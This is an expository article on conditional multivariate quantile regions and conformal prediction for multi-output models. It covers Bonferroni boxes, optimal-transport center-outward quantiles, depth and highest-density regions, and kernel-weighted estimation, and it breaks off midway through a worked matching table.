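# Conditional multivariate quantile regions for multi-output AI predictions: where coverage guarantees hold and where they fail

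## Joint predictions and what a coverage guarantee promises

A conditional multivariate quantile region is a set of plausible outcomes for a model that predicts several numbers at once, which is called multi-output prediction. The model takes an input X and forecasts an output vector Y with d components. A procedure can also return a prediction region, a set of output vectors that should contain the true Y with a stated probability. This probability is the target coverage, 1 − α, so α = 0.1 means 90%. The order τ of a quantile region is the share of probability it contains, and a region of higher order encloses every region of lower order. The region is "conditional" because it changes with the input.

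Fan and Sesia (2025), in *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization*, describe a financial institution that uses a model to forecast a customer's credit-line utilization, monthly spending and credit score from that customer's data. A lending decision depends on all three together, and a large error in one can spoil the decision even if the other two forecasts are excellent. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (Dheur, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) gives similar examples from medicine, where the outputs are one patient's blood pressure and cholesterol, and from transport, where the two coordinates of a taxi passenger's drop-off point form a single output.

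For one output, quantile regression is the classical tool, and Bassett and Koenker introduced it in *Regression Quantiles* (1978). The τ-quantile of a random number is the value it stays below with probability τ. One can find it without sorting anything, by minimizing the expected value of the check loss

$$\rho_\tau(y-a) = (y-a)\,\big(\tau - \mathbf{1}\{y<a\}\big)$$

over the candidate value a. At τ = 0.9, an outcome one unit above a costs 0.9 and an outcome one unit below costs 0.1. Raising a slightly therefore saves τ for each outcome above it and costs 1 − τ for each outcome below, and the two effects balance exactly where a fraction τ of the probability lies below a. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, recounts the step that he and Bassett then took: replace the constant a with a linear function of the input. The fitted function has roughly τn of the n observations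 below it. A neural network trained on the same loss does the same job with more flexibility. Fit the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles, and the result is an approximate 90% interval that widens and narrows with the input. The count of τn applies only to the data used for fitting, though. New observations are another matter, and so are several outputs at once.

### Why separate intervals fall short

Suppose the lender has a correct 90% interval for each of its three forecasts. If misses on the three outputs are independent, all three intervals contain their targets with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so more than a quarter of customers have at least one output outside its interval. With ten outputs and independent misses, the probability that all the intervals contain their targets drops to about 35%.

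The misses need not be independent. If the intervals for all three outputs miss for the same customers, joint coverage is 90%; if no customer has more than one miss, it is 70%. The individual error rates are the same in all these cases, so they don't determine joint coverage. The model may still have learned how the outputs depend on each other. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a Google DeepMind weather model that is trained only on a score for each separate location but whose forecasts still capture joint spatial structure. Reporting only one error bar per location discards that structure.

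The standard repair is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error equally among the outputs. Write $A_j$ for the event that output j falls outside its interval, and build each interval so that $\mathbb{P}(A_j) \le \alpha/d$. Then

$$\mathbb{P}(A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_d) \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathbb{P}(A_j) \;\le\; \alpha .$$

For three outputs and a 90% joint target, each interval needs coverage of 1 − 0.1/3, or about 96.7%. The inequality holds under any dependence, which makes the method appealing, but the intervals can be wider than necessary because the sum counts a customer twice when two of their outputs fall outside their intervals. *Conformal prediction regions for dependent censored lifetimes* (2026) states that the bound is strict if and only if at least two of the miss events overlap with positive probability. Under independence the overlap is small, and three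 96.7% intervals hold jointly 90.3% of the time, just above the target. If the misses coincide completely, joint coverage is 96.7%, and plain 90% intervals would have been enough. For normally distributed errors, the corrected intervals are about 29% wider than the plain ones, so in that extreme case the lender reports a box with more than twice the necessary volume.

Even a box with exactly the right coverage can describe the likely outcomes poorly. A customer who spends more than forecast probably also draws more on the credit line, so these two errors tend to move together. A box that includes high spending and low utilization separately also includes their combination, which almost never occurs. For two normal errors, the 90% ellipse has about 6% less area than the 90% Bonferroni box when the correlation is zero, and 59% less when it is 0.9.

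Experiments point the same way. In a simulated example, Dheur and colleagues found that two box-producing methods followed the changing spread of the data but could not match the round contours of the true distribution. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) compared joint regions with Bonferroni boxes for predicted physical quantities such as energy and stress, and found the joint regions consistently smaller where the two had similar coverage. (Uncorrected separate intervals gave the smallest sets of all, which is no recommendation, since they lack joint coverage.)

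A box is equivalent to d simultaneous intervals, so a loan officer can read it without a plot. Fan and Sesia defend boxes on this ground, and add that in many applications the main difficulty is differences in the scale of error across outputs, more than dependence between them. In those applications, rescaling the sides of the box recovers much of the loss. Rescaling cannot remove the empty corners, and the case for more flexible regions is strongest where those corners are large.

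### Marginal and conditional coverage

Whatever its shape, a region needs a precise statement of how often it is right. The usual one is marginal coverage. Let $\hat C$ be a region computed from n past observations, and let $(X, Y)$ be a new case. Marginal coverage at level 1 − α means

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y \in \hat C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

When Y is a vector, coverage means that the whole vector lies in the region. The coverage probability averages over the new input, the new output, and the past observations that determined the region.

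Conditional coverage fixes the input:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y \in \hat C(x) \,\big|\, X=x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for almost every } x .$$

Here the average is still over the output and the past observations, but no longer over inputs, so the lender cannot offset poor coverage for one customer type with generous coverage for another.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, illustrate the gap between marginal and conditional coverage with two groups of people. Group A makes up 90% of the population and group B the other 10%. A procedure that always covers A and never covers B has 90% marginal coverage. Requiring 90% coverage within each group would fix this example, but conditional coverage is stricter because it must hold at every input value, and therefore in every possible subgroup.

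Less contrived failures come from heteroskedasticity, where the spread of the error depends on the input. Suppose half of the lender's customers are salaried, with normally distributed spending errors of standard deviation 100, and half are self-employed, with standard deviation 300. An interval of 385 on either side of the forecast has 90% coverage overall, but it covers practically all of the salaried customers and only 80% of the self-employed. A user who sees only the marginal figure can't detect this difference. Most users therefore want conditional coverage, but no method that makes no assumptions about the data can guarantee it from a finite sample and still return informative regions for continuous inputs.

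### Exchangeability and split conformal prediction

Marginal coverage requires only that the observations, including the new one, be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not change when they are reordered. Independent draws from a fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite population. Exchangeable observations can be dependent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the example of two binary variables where the outcomes (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8 and the outcomes (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8. Swapping the variables does not change their joint distribution, but they differ with probability 3/4, whereas independent variables with the same marginal distributions would differ with probability 1/2.

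Split conformal prediction turns this symmetry into a prediction interval. For a single output and n held-out calibration observations, it has four steps:

1. Fit a model $\hat f$ on a separate training set, and choose a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$ that is large when y disagrees with the prediction. The simplest choice is the absolute error $|y-\hat f(x)|$.
2. Compute the score $S_i = s(X_i, Y_i)$ for every calibration observation.
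3. Sort the scores and let $\hat q$ be the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest. If that rank exceeds n, set $\hat q = \infty$.
4. For a new input x, return every y with $s(x,y) \le \hat q$.

With 99 calibration customers and α = 0.1, the rank in step 3 is 90. If the 90th smallest spending error is 420, every customer's interval is the forecast plus or minus 420. Under exchangeability, the new customer's score is equally likely to have any rank among the hundred, so marginal coverage is at least 90%. When ties have probability zero, it is also at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. The guarantee holds even if the model is very poor, but the intervals will be wide. Their width is constant here because the score is the absolute error, and other scores let the width vary with the input.

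The guarantee averages over calibration samples, but the lender calibrates only once, and the coverage of that one calibrated procedure may be above or below the target. For independent data and continuous scores, Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of this coverage, a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where $l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$. With 1,000 calibration points and a 90% target, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. With 100 points, the range is roughly 84% to 96%.

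Exchangeability is a mild mathematical assumption, but deployment can easily break it. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs while the distribution of Y given X stays the same, as when the lender begins to attract younger customers who behave like the young customers it already had. Concept shift is a change in the distribution of Y given X, as when a recession alters what the same kind of customer spends. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) treats the case where both happen together. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) points out that the data identify a covariate shift but not a shift in Y given X. Inputs from the new environment are enough to estimate covariate shift, but detecting concept shift also requires new outcomes.

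Step 3 is harder with several outputs because error vectors, unlike numbers, have no natural order. The simplest solution is to score each vector by its largest absolute component. Coverage still holds because the score is a single number, but the region becomes a cube with the same width for every output, and the output with the largest errors determines that width. Rousseau and Messoudi (2026), in *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression*, note that this is conservative when outputs have different scales. In the lending example, a half-width of 420 may suit monthly spending but is useless for utilization measured in percentage points.

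Calibrating each output separately with a Bonferroni correction avoids the common half-width but needs more data. Each threshold must be set at level 1 − α/d, and the required rank exceeds n, making the intervals infinite, unless $n \ge d/\alpha - 1$. At a 90% target, three outputs need at least 29 calibration points and a hundred outputs need 999, while a single joint score needs 9 for any number of outputs. In the energy example of *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation*, the corrected level allowed no misses, and measured coverage stopped rising and fell short of the higher targets, which the joint method met.

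### Two meanings of "distribution-free"

Papers on multivariate quantiles and papers on conformal prediction both claim results that hold for any data distribution, but the claim means something different in each field.

In the quantile literature, the claim concerns a population region, one defined from the true distribution P. Del Barrio, González-Sanz and Hallin (2022), in *Nonparametric Multiple-Output Center-Outward Quantile Regression*, define for each input x a family of nested regions $\mathbb{C}_\pm(\tau \mid x)$, using optimal transport to order outcomes from the center outward, and these satisfy

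$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y \in \mathbb{C}_\pm(\tau \mid x)\,\big|\,X=x\big) = \tau$$

for every x, every order τ between 0 and 1 and every P, provided the distributions have densities. This is exact and conditional, which makes it sound like everything a user could ask for. But the region in the formula is itself a function of P. Change the distribution and the region moves with it, and that is how its content stays at τ. Nobody outside a simulation knows P.

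Conformal prediction guarantees that a region $\hat C$ computed from n observations contains a new output with probability at least 1 − α, for every distribution P and every n. This is called a "finite-sample" guarantee, and for split conformal prediction it is marginal.

The population claim does not imply the conformal one, as an example with a single output and no input shows. The true 0.9-quantile of any continuous distribution has probability exactly 0.9 below it. The empirical 0.9-quantile of ten independent observations is the ninth smallest value. A new observation is equally likely to fall into any of the eleven intervals that the ten values create, so it falls below this estimate with probability 9/11, or 81.8%, about eight points short of the target. The conformal rule uses the tenth smallest value instead, which gives 10/11, or 90.9%.

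In this toy case the shortfall is the same for every continuous distribution, so moving up one rank corrects it. No such universal adjustment exists for an estimated multivariate region that varies with the input, because its error depends on the shape of the unknown distribution and on how quickly that shape changes with the input. Del Barrio and colleagues prove that their estimated regions are consistent, meaning that they converge to the population regions as n grows, but this gives no lower bound on coverage at n = 500. Ndiaye (2025), in *Beyond Uncertainty Sets*, attributes the problem to the transport map. The map is fitted to match the calibration observations exactly, without the future observation, so it doesn't treat the two alike, and applying it to the future observation adds an uncontrolled approximation error.

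The converse also fails, because a procedure can have exact coverage and carry no information about Y. For example, a procedure can ignore the data and return the whole output space with probability 0.9 and the empty set otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 90% for every distribution and sample size, even conditional on each input. A finite-sample coverage guarantee fixes how often a region contains Y but does not constrain its shape. The population quantile region has a well-defined shape at each input, but its definition gives no coverage guarantee for estimates of it. Several recent methods therefore estimate the shape first and then set its size on held-out data.

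## Ordering vectors from the center outward with optimal transport

A method that estimates a region's shape needs an order for adding outcomes to the region, but vectors have no natural order. Suppose one of the lender's customers spends 200 more than forecast and uses 5 points less of the credit line, while another spends 100 less and uses 10 points more. Neither outcome is larger. Ranking each output separately gives every customer several ranks instead of one, and those ranks change when someone replaces two outputs with, say, their sum and difference.

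Hallin, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Distribution and Quantile Functions, Ranks, and Signs in dimension d*, conclude that a useful order has to come from the distribution itself. They also argue that it should run from the center outward, because "left" and "right" have no meaning in a plane. Chernozhukov, Galichon and colleagues (2014), in *Monge-Kantorovich Depth, Quantiles, Ranks, and Signs*, had already proposed such an order using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the least cost. The conditional regions of del Barrio and colleagues apply the same construction to the distribution of Y at each input. Fixing the input gives a single distribution P, which is all the construction needs.

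### From the number line to the unit ball

For one output, let F(y) be the probability that Y is at most y. The rescaled function

$$F_\pm(y) = 2F(y) - 1$$

rises from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at the median. Its sign shows on which side of the median y lies, and its absolute value is the probability of the central interval that has y as an endpoint. An outcome at the 95th percentile gets the value 0.9 and one at the 5th percentile gets −0.9. If Y has a continuous distribution, $F_\pm(Y)$ is uniform between −1 and 1.

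In d dimensions, the unit ball replaces the interval from −1 to 1, and the spherical uniform distribution replaces the ordinary uniform. A draw from this distribution has a random direction and, independently, a distance from the center that is uniform between 0 and 1. The distance is chosen this way so that the ball of radius τ has probability exactly τ in every dimension. This concentrates the draws near the center. In the plane, for example, the disc of radius 0.5 has a quarter of the unit disc's area but half of the probability.

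The next step is a map that carries P onto the spherical uniform, and there are far too many of them. Take any such map, then turn each sphere inside the ball by a different angle, and the result is another one. A map could even cut the outcomes into pieces and send neighbors to opposite sides of the ball. Optimal transport selects the map T with the smallest average squared distance,

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}\,\|Y - T(Y)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } T(Y) \text{ being spherical uniform.}$$

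Two outcomes on a line show why squared distance is the right transport cost. Suppose the outcomes 1 and 4 must go to the positions −0.5 and 0.5. Keeping their order gives a total of 1.5² + 3.5² = 14.5, and swapping them gives 0.5² + 4.5² = 20.5. With plain distances, both arrangements total 5, so minimizing the total wouldn't determine the order. In any dimension, swapping the destinations $u_1$ and $u_2$ of two outcomes $y_1$ and $y_2$ adds $2\langle y_1-y_2,\, u_1-u_2\rangle$ to the total squared distance. In an optimal arrangement this inner product is never negative, so the direction from one outcome to another and the direction between their destinations are never more than 90° apart.

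By Yann Brenier's 1991 theorem, if P has a density and finite variances, an optimal map exists, is unique up to outcomes of probability zero, and is the gradient of a convex function φ. Conversely, if the gradient of a convex function carries P onto the spherical uniform, it is the optimal map, which makes candidates easy to check. In one dimension, the gradient of a convex function is a nondecreasing function, so the optimal map is $2F-1$.

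Robert McCann removed the condition on variances in 1995. Under a very heavy-tailed distribution, the average squared distance is infinite for every map and there is nothing to minimize. There is still exactly one gradient of a convex function that does the job, again up to probability zero. Hallin and colleagues therefore define the map by this property,

$$\mathbf{F}_\pm = \nabla \varphi, \qquad \mathbf{F}_\pm(Y) \text{ spherical uniform},$$

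and the least-cost description becomes an interpretation that is available when variances are finite. They call $\mathbf{F}_\pm$ the center-outward distribution function. Its inverse $\mathbf{Q}_\pm$, which runs from the ball back to the outcomes, is the center-outward quantile function.

### Ranks, directions and regions

The map turns each outcome y into a point of the ball, and that point has two parts. Its distance from the center, $\|\mathbf{F}_\pm(y)\|$, is the center-outward rank, a number between 0 and 1. Its direction is the multivariate version of a plus or minus sign. The quantile region of order τ collects the outcomes of rank at most τ, so it is the preimage of the ball of radius τ:

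$$\mathbb{C}(\tau) = \{\, y : \|\mathbf{F}_\pm(y)\| \le \tau \,\}.$$

Its probability follows in one line, because the distance of a spherical uniform point U from the center is uniform between 0 and 1:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y \in \mathbb{C}(\tau)\big) = \mathbb{P}\big(\|\mathbf{F}_\pm(Y)\| \le \tau\big) = \mathbb{P}\big(\|U\| \le \tau\big) = \tau .$$

The regions are nested because an outcome of rank at most 0.5 also has rank at most 0.9. With one output, the condition $|2F(y)-1| \le \tau$ means that F(y) lies between (1 − τ)/2 and (1 + τ)/2. At τ = 0.9, the region is the interval from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, which is the same interval that ordinary quantile regression estimates.

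None of this uses the least-cost property. The map that sends neighbors to opposite sides of the ball would also produce nested regions with probability exactly τ, but each region would be in scattered fragments. Requiring the map to be the gradient of a convex function gives the regions a sensible shape, but isn't necessary for exact probability.

The standard bivariate normal, with two independent outputs of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is one of the few cases that anyone can solve by hand. The distance of Y from the origin has distribution function

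$$G(r) = 1 - e^{-r^2/2},$$

and the direction of Y is uniform and independent of that distance. So the map

$$\mathbf{F}_\pm(y) = \frac{y}{\|y\|}\, G(\|y\|)$$

keeps the direction and replaces the distance with a uniform one. Its output is spherical uniform. It is also the gradient of a convex function, namely the integral of G from 0 to ‖y‖, so by Brenier's theorem it is the optimal map. The outcome (1, 1), for example, lies at distance 1.41 from the origin and has rank $1 - e^{-1}$, or 0.63. Setting G(r) = τ gives the region of order τ, a disc around the origin with radius

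$$r(\tau) = \sqrt{-2\ln(1-\tau)} .$$

The radius is 1.18 for the 50% region and 2.15 for the 90% region. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that the same method works for every distribution that looks the same in all directions, though each has its own G. Estimates from data approach these circles slowly. In simulations by Hallin and colleagues, the 90% contour estimated from 500 observations still had marked spikes inside and outside the true circle.

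### Depth, directional quantiles and highest density

Statisticians had other ways to order vectors long before optimal transport. The most popular is Tukey's halfspace depth. In the plane, the depth of a point y is the smallest probability of any half-plane whose edge passes through y:

$$D(y) = \min_{\|u\|=1} \mathbb{P}\big(u^\top (Y-y) \ge 0\big).$$

Points in the middle of the distribution have depths up to 1/2, and points far from it have depths near 0. A depth region contains every point with depth at least δ.

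Directional quantiles define a half-plane for each direction u, containing the points y where $u^\top y$ is at most the 1 − δ quantile of $u^\top Y$. The intersection of these half-planes contains exactly the points with depth at least δ, so it is again the Tukey region. This construction is practical because each direction needs only single-output quantile regression.

A highest-density region contains every outcome whose probability density is at least c, where c is chosen so that the region has probability τ. No other region with probability τ has a smaller volume, because replacing outcomes in the region with outcomes of density below c requires more volume for the same probability.

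| Region | Probability | Shape | Two separated modes | After rescaling one output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center-outward, order τ | τ by construction | can be non-convex | bridges the gap | can contain different cases |
| Tukey or directional, depth δ | varies with P at fixed δ | always convex | bridges the gap | contains the same cases |
| Highest density, content τ | τ by choice of threshold | can be non-convex | can split into separate pieces | contains the same cases |

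Del Barrio and colleagues regard the probability column as decisive against depth. At depth 0.1, every half-plane in the intersection has probability 90%, but the intersection itself has probability 56% for the standard bivariate normal and 48% for a uniform distribution on a square. They argue that nobody would accept as a median a number with 40% of the probability below it under one distribution and 60% under another. This objection is fair if δ is used to label the region. But a user who knows P can pick the δ that gives 90%, as is done for highest-density regions, and Chernozhukov and colleagues also index depth regions by their probability content. In the transport construction, each rank is already a probability, so an outcome of rank 0.63 lies on the boundary of the 63% region, whatever P is.

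The difference in shape is harder to correct. Chernozhukov and colleagues drew 9,999 observations from a banana-shaped distribution. The transport contours followed the curve of the data, while the Tukey contours, which are always convex, ran straight across the hollow of the banana. The deepest point by Tukey's measure lay close to the edge of the data.

Hallin and colleagues report a less clear-cut result for a banana-shaped mixture of three normal distributions. Even with 10,000 observations, the outer transport contours only partly followed the hollow, because the smoothing between observations fills empty areas with nearly straight lines. They concede that Tukey contours may seem to describe data almost as well with less computation, but reply that depth has no counterpart to the directions that transport provides. When they traced the ball's radii back into the data, the resulting curves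 parted around the hollow, showing the low density there. Both comparisons are two-dimensional simulations by proponents of the transport method. They show that the method can capture a bent shape but needs a lot of data to do so well.

Convexity is only a minor limitation of depth regions when errors are roughly elliptical. These regions have the advantage that changing units does not affect which cases they contain. Highest-density regions also follow bent shapes, but they require a density estimate, which becomes difficult with many outputs. Even in one dimension, they can differ from the intervals given by ordinary quantiles. For an exponential waiting time with mean 1, the central 50% interval runs from 0.29 to 1.39, while the 50% highest-density region runs from 0 to 0.69, which is shorter but leaves no probability below it.

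Separated modes are the best argument for highest-density regions. Suppose a model predicts that a taxi passenger will go to either the airport or the station, with equal probability. The predicted distribution around each destination is standard normal, and each destination is 4 units from the midpoint between them. The density at the midpoint is about 1,500 times lower than at either peak. By symmetry, though, the transport map sends the midpoint to the center of the ball, so it has rank 0 and belongs to every quantile region, however small its order. The 90% highest-density region consists of two nearly circular areas around the destinations and excludes the middle.

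Hallin and colleagues simulated such a two-cluster mixture and presented the unbroken contours as an advantage because they remain nested, as quantiles should. Highest-density regions are also nested, so this property doesn't favor either method. The better reason to accept contours that cover the space between the clusters is consistency with one dimension, where the median of a two-peaked distribution also falls between the peaks. This convention is reasonable for ranking observations, but it is a serious defect for a dispatcher who wants to know where the passenger might go.

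### Density bounds, convex support and gaps

Exact probability content requires little of P beyond a density, but it fails when P has point masses. For example, if 10% of customers have zero utilization and identical values for the other outputs, a map must send them all to one point of the ball and cannot spread that 10% over an area. Exact content also fails for outputs that must sum to one, because they lie on a surface with no volume.

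For the regions to also be closed, connected and strictly nested, with continuous boundaries, the inverse map $\mathbf{Q}_\pm$ must be continuous everywhere except perhaps at the center of the ball. Figalli (2018) proved this continuity for densities that are positive on the whole space, in *On the Continuity of Center-Outward Distribution and Quantile Functions*. *A note on the Regularity of Center-Outward Distribution and Quantile Functions* (2019) extended the result to distributions whose support, the set where outcomes can occur, is convex. Both results require the density to stay between two positive constants on every bounded part of the support. The constants can differ between parts, so the normal distribution qualifies even though its density approaches zero far from the mean.

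A change of variables shows what these conditions prevent. Write p for the density of P and $c_d$ for the surface area of the unit sphere. At each point u of the ball other than its center,

$$p\big(\mathbf{Q}_\pm(u)\big)\,\det D\mathbf{Q}_\pm(u) = \frac{1}{c_d\,\|u\|^{d-1}} ,$$

where the determinant measures how much $\mathbf{Q}_\pm$ expands volume near u. Where p is small, the map has to stretch a little piece of the ball over a wide area. If p is zero across a whole gap between two clusters, stretching is not enough, and the map must tear. The right-hand side is infinite at u = 0 when there are two or more outputs, which is why the center needs separate treatment. With one or two outputs the regions still shrink to a single median point. With more, they may shrink to a convex set of zero volume.

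The regions can be nonconvex even when the support is convex. The banana built from normal distributions has positive density everywhere, so its support is the whole plane, which is convex. The theorem would not cover a banana with zero density outside its edges.

When the support has a gap, the definition of the region becomes ambiguous. Hallin and colleagues define it both as the set of outcomes of rank at most τ and as the image of the ball of radius τ under $\mathbf{Q}_\pm$. The two sets differ only by outcomes of total probability zero, but those can include the whole gap. For a single output that is uniform on the two intervals from −3 to −2 and from 2 to 3, F equals 1/2 across the gap, so every impossible value there has rank 0. The 50% region by rank is the interval from −2.5 to 2.5, while the second definition gives the intervals from −2.5 to −2 and from 2 to 2.5. Anyone who tests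 candidate outcomes by computing their ranks is using the first definition and would count the impossible values as the most central.

Hallin and colleagues also tried 10,000 observations from a uniform distribution on two separated half-discs. The direction curves showed the gap, but the contours alone did not. The estimated median set changed noticeably between two independent runs.

### Units, axes and the reference distribution

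Squared distance adds up errors in different outputs, so units matter. Minimizing the average squared distance is the same as maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_1 T_1(Y) + \dots + Y_d T_d(Y)\,\big].$$

If the lender records spending in cents instead of dollars, the spending term becomes a hundred times larger, so the best map aligns spending more closely with its axis of the ball and the other outputs less closely with theirs.

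On this subject Hallin and colleagues remark only that the ball behaves better than the unit cube, whose edges and corners depend on the choice of axes. (Vector quantile regression, an earlier transport method, uses the cube.) *On the Finite-Sample Performance of Measure Transportation-Based Multivariate Rank Tests* (2021) adds that quantile functions with non-spherical references lack some of the features that one expects of quantiles. *On universally consistent and fully distribution-free rank tests of vector independence* (2020) lists the changes that the ball respects: shifts, rotations and reflections, and multiplication of all outputs by one positive number. If O is a rotation or reflection, a > 0, and the new data are v + aOY, then

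$$\mathbf{F}^{\text{new}}_\pm(v + aOy) = O\,\mathbf{F}_\pm(y).$$

The proof replaces the old convex function φ with $a\,\varphi\big(O^\top(w-v)/a\big)$, which is convex in w and has the required gradient. Ranks don't change, and each region moves with the data. A taxi company can therefore rotate its map or switch both coordinates from kilometers to miles without changing which destinations are in the 90% region.

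The lender does not have this freedom, because its outputs have different units. *Fully distribution-free center-outward rank tests for multiple-output regression and MANOVA* (2020) states that these properties do not extend to other linear changes. If we multiply the first of two outputs by s, the old map becomes $T(w_1,w_2)=\nabla\varphi(w_1/s,\,w_2)$. The matrix of partial derivatives of a gradient is always symmetric, but the off-diagonal entries for T are $\varphi_{12}$, the mixed second derivative of φ, and $\varphi_{12}/s$. These are equal only if s = 1 or $\varphi_{12}=0$. Otherwise T is not a gradient, so the optimal map for the rescaled data is different. The new 90% region still has probability exactly 90%, but it may contain different customers.

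Normal distributions make the effect concrete. With two independent standard outputs the regions are discs. After multiplication of the first output by s, one would expect the familiar ellipses, the same discs stretched by the factor s. With S the diagonal matrix that has entries s and 1, the map from the ball that produces those ellipses with the right probabilities is

$$Q(u) = \frac{r(\|u\|)}{\|u\|}\,S u, \qquad r(\tau)=\sqrt{-2\ln(1-\tau)} .$$

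The off-diagonal derivatives of Q match only if s = 1 or r(τ) is proportional to τ, and r(τ) is not proportional to τ for the normal distribution. The symmetry of the distribution and the rule against opposing moves exclude other maps onto the same ellipses, because those maps would have to slide or flip points along them. So the center-outward regions of the stretched normal are not all ellipses of the usual kind. The same is true of every correlated normal, because a rotation turns it into one with independent outputs of unequal spread. The departure may resemble what Hallin and colleagues found in simulations of uniform distributions on a triangle and a square, where the contours near the center were circles and only the outer ones took on the shape of the support.

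A different reference distribution brings the ellipses back. Chernozhukov and colleagues mention the standard Gaussian as an alternative to the spherical uniform. The optimal map from it to a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ is linear,

$$Q(u) = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}u ,$$

and it is the gradient of the convex function $\mu^\top u + \tfrac12 u^\top \Sigma^{1/2} u$. In two dimensions, the ball of radius r(τ) has Gaussian probability τ, and its image is the usual ellipse of content τ. The choice of reference distribution therefore affects the shape of a region even when P is known perfectly. A Gaussian reference does not cure the dependence on units in general, though, since the symmetry calculation for T applies to it too. It helps with normal distributions because the map is then linear.

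The more general remedy is to standardize the outputs before computing the map. *Center-Outward R-Estimation for Semiparametric VARMA Models* (2019) notes that subtracting a location and multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ would make the ranks unaffected by any invertible linear change of the outputs. Elliptical distributions then get their usual elliptical regions, even with the spherical uniform reference. Chernozhukov and colleagues' statement that their depth agrees with Tukey's for elliptical distributions refers to depth computed after this transformation.

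Standardization requires estimating μ and Σ, and a few extreme observations can distort the ordinary sample covariance. Dividing each output by its own standard deviation is simpler and removes the dependence on units, but the region can still depend on the choice of axes. For example, a lender that models spending and the unpaid balance can get a different region from one that models their sum and difference.

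## Estimating regions, contours and tubes that depend on the input

The transport construction starts from a known distribution, but the lender has only data and needs a separate distribution for every kind of customer. If the inputs include age, income and length of credit history, every past customer may have a different combination of values. The lender then has at most one observed output at any given x, which is not enough to estimate a distribution. Del Barrio and colleagues therefore compute a transport map from the outputs of customers with similar inputs.

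At each input x, the target is the map $\mathbf{Q}_\pm(u \mid x)$ from the unit ball to the outcomes. The image of the ball of radius τ is the quantile region $\mathbb{C}_\pm(\tau \mid x)$, and the image of the sphere of radius τ is the quantile contour. Stacking the regions over all inputs gives the quantile tube

$$\mathbb{T}_\pm(\tau) = \{(x,y) : y \in \mathbb{C}_\pm(\tau \mid x)\}.$$

With one input and two outputs, the tube is a solid in three dimensions, and the region is its cross-section at x. A new pair (X, Y) falls inside the population tube with probability τ because every cross-section has conditional content τ. A tube that contains the pair with probability τ need not have conditional content τ at every x, so marginal coverage does not imply conditional coverage.

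The estimated regions at each x are nested, like the population regions, because a single map produces them all. But in ordinary quantile regression, separately fitted quantile lines can cross.

### Weighting outputs by the closeness of their inputs

The estimator first replaces the unknown distribution of Y at x with a weighted sample,

$$\hat P_x = \sum_{j=1}^n w_j(x)\,\delta_{Y_j}, \qquad w_j(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^n w_j(x) = 1,$$

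where $\delta_{Y_j}$ is a unit of probability placed at the observed output $Y_j$. The weights depend only on the inputs. The k-nearest-neighbors rule gives weight 1/k to the k observations whose inputs are closest to x and zero to the rest. A kernel rule lets the weight fall off gradually:

$$w_j(x) = \frac{K\big((X_j-x)/h\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^n K\big((X_i-x)/h\big)} .$$

The kernel K is often the Gaussian $K(z)=e^{-\|z\|^2}$, and the bandwidth h sets how far the averaging reaches.

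The theory holds for any weights that are consistent in Charles Stone's (1977) sense, meaning that for a single real-valued output, the weighted average converges to the conditional mean as n grows. Nearest-neighbor weights are consistent if k → ∞ and k/n → 0, so that the number of neighbors grows without limit while their share of the data shrinks to zero. Weights from a kernel that is zero outside a bounded window are consistent if h → 0 and $nh^m \to \infty$, where m is the number of inputs. These conditions have the same meaning, because $nh^m$ is proportional to the number of observations in the window.

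Having many inputs is also a problem, because the window must then span much of each input's range to hold enough data. If it has to hold 11% of the data, as in one of the simulations below, it spans 11% of the range of a single uniformly distributed input. With ten independent uniform inputs, a cubic window holding the same share of the data spans 80% of the range of each, so the "neighbors" in it are hardly similar.

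The distance between inputs also depends on their units. Del Barrio and colleagues offer a variant that accounts for the distribution of the inputs by first transporting them to a ball and looking for neighbors there. With a single input, it gives the same neighbors as the usual rule.

### Transporting a grid to the weighted outputs

The next step approximates the spherical uniform distribution with a grid of N points $g_1, \dots, g_N$. The grid consists of $N_S$ directions, spread evenly over the sphere, and $N_R$ radii $j/(N_R+1)$ on each, with or without the center. A linear program then finds the cheapest way to move the grid onto the weighted outputs:

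$$\min_{\pi_{ij}\ge 0}\; \sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{j=1}^n \tfrac12\|Y_j-g_i\|^2\,\pi_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j \pi_{ij}=\tfrac1N, \;\; \sum_i \pi_{ij}=w_j(x).$$

Here $\pi_{ij}$ is the amount of probability sent from grid point $g_i$ to output $Y_j$.

A case with k = N = 4 is small enough to solve by hand. With one radius, 0.5, and four directions, the grid points are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5), (−0.5, 0) and (0, −0.5). Suppose the four customers nearest to x have the outputs A = (5, 4), B = (3, 1), C = (0, 2) and D = (2, 0), in standardized units. All the weights are 1/4, so the program reduces to matching each customer with a different grid point. The best matching is again the one with the largest sum of inner products. The table gives twice the inner product for each pair.

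| Customer | Right (0.5, 0) | Up (0, 0.5) | Left (−0.5, 0) | Down (0, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5, 4) | 5 | 4 | −5 | −4 |
| B (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
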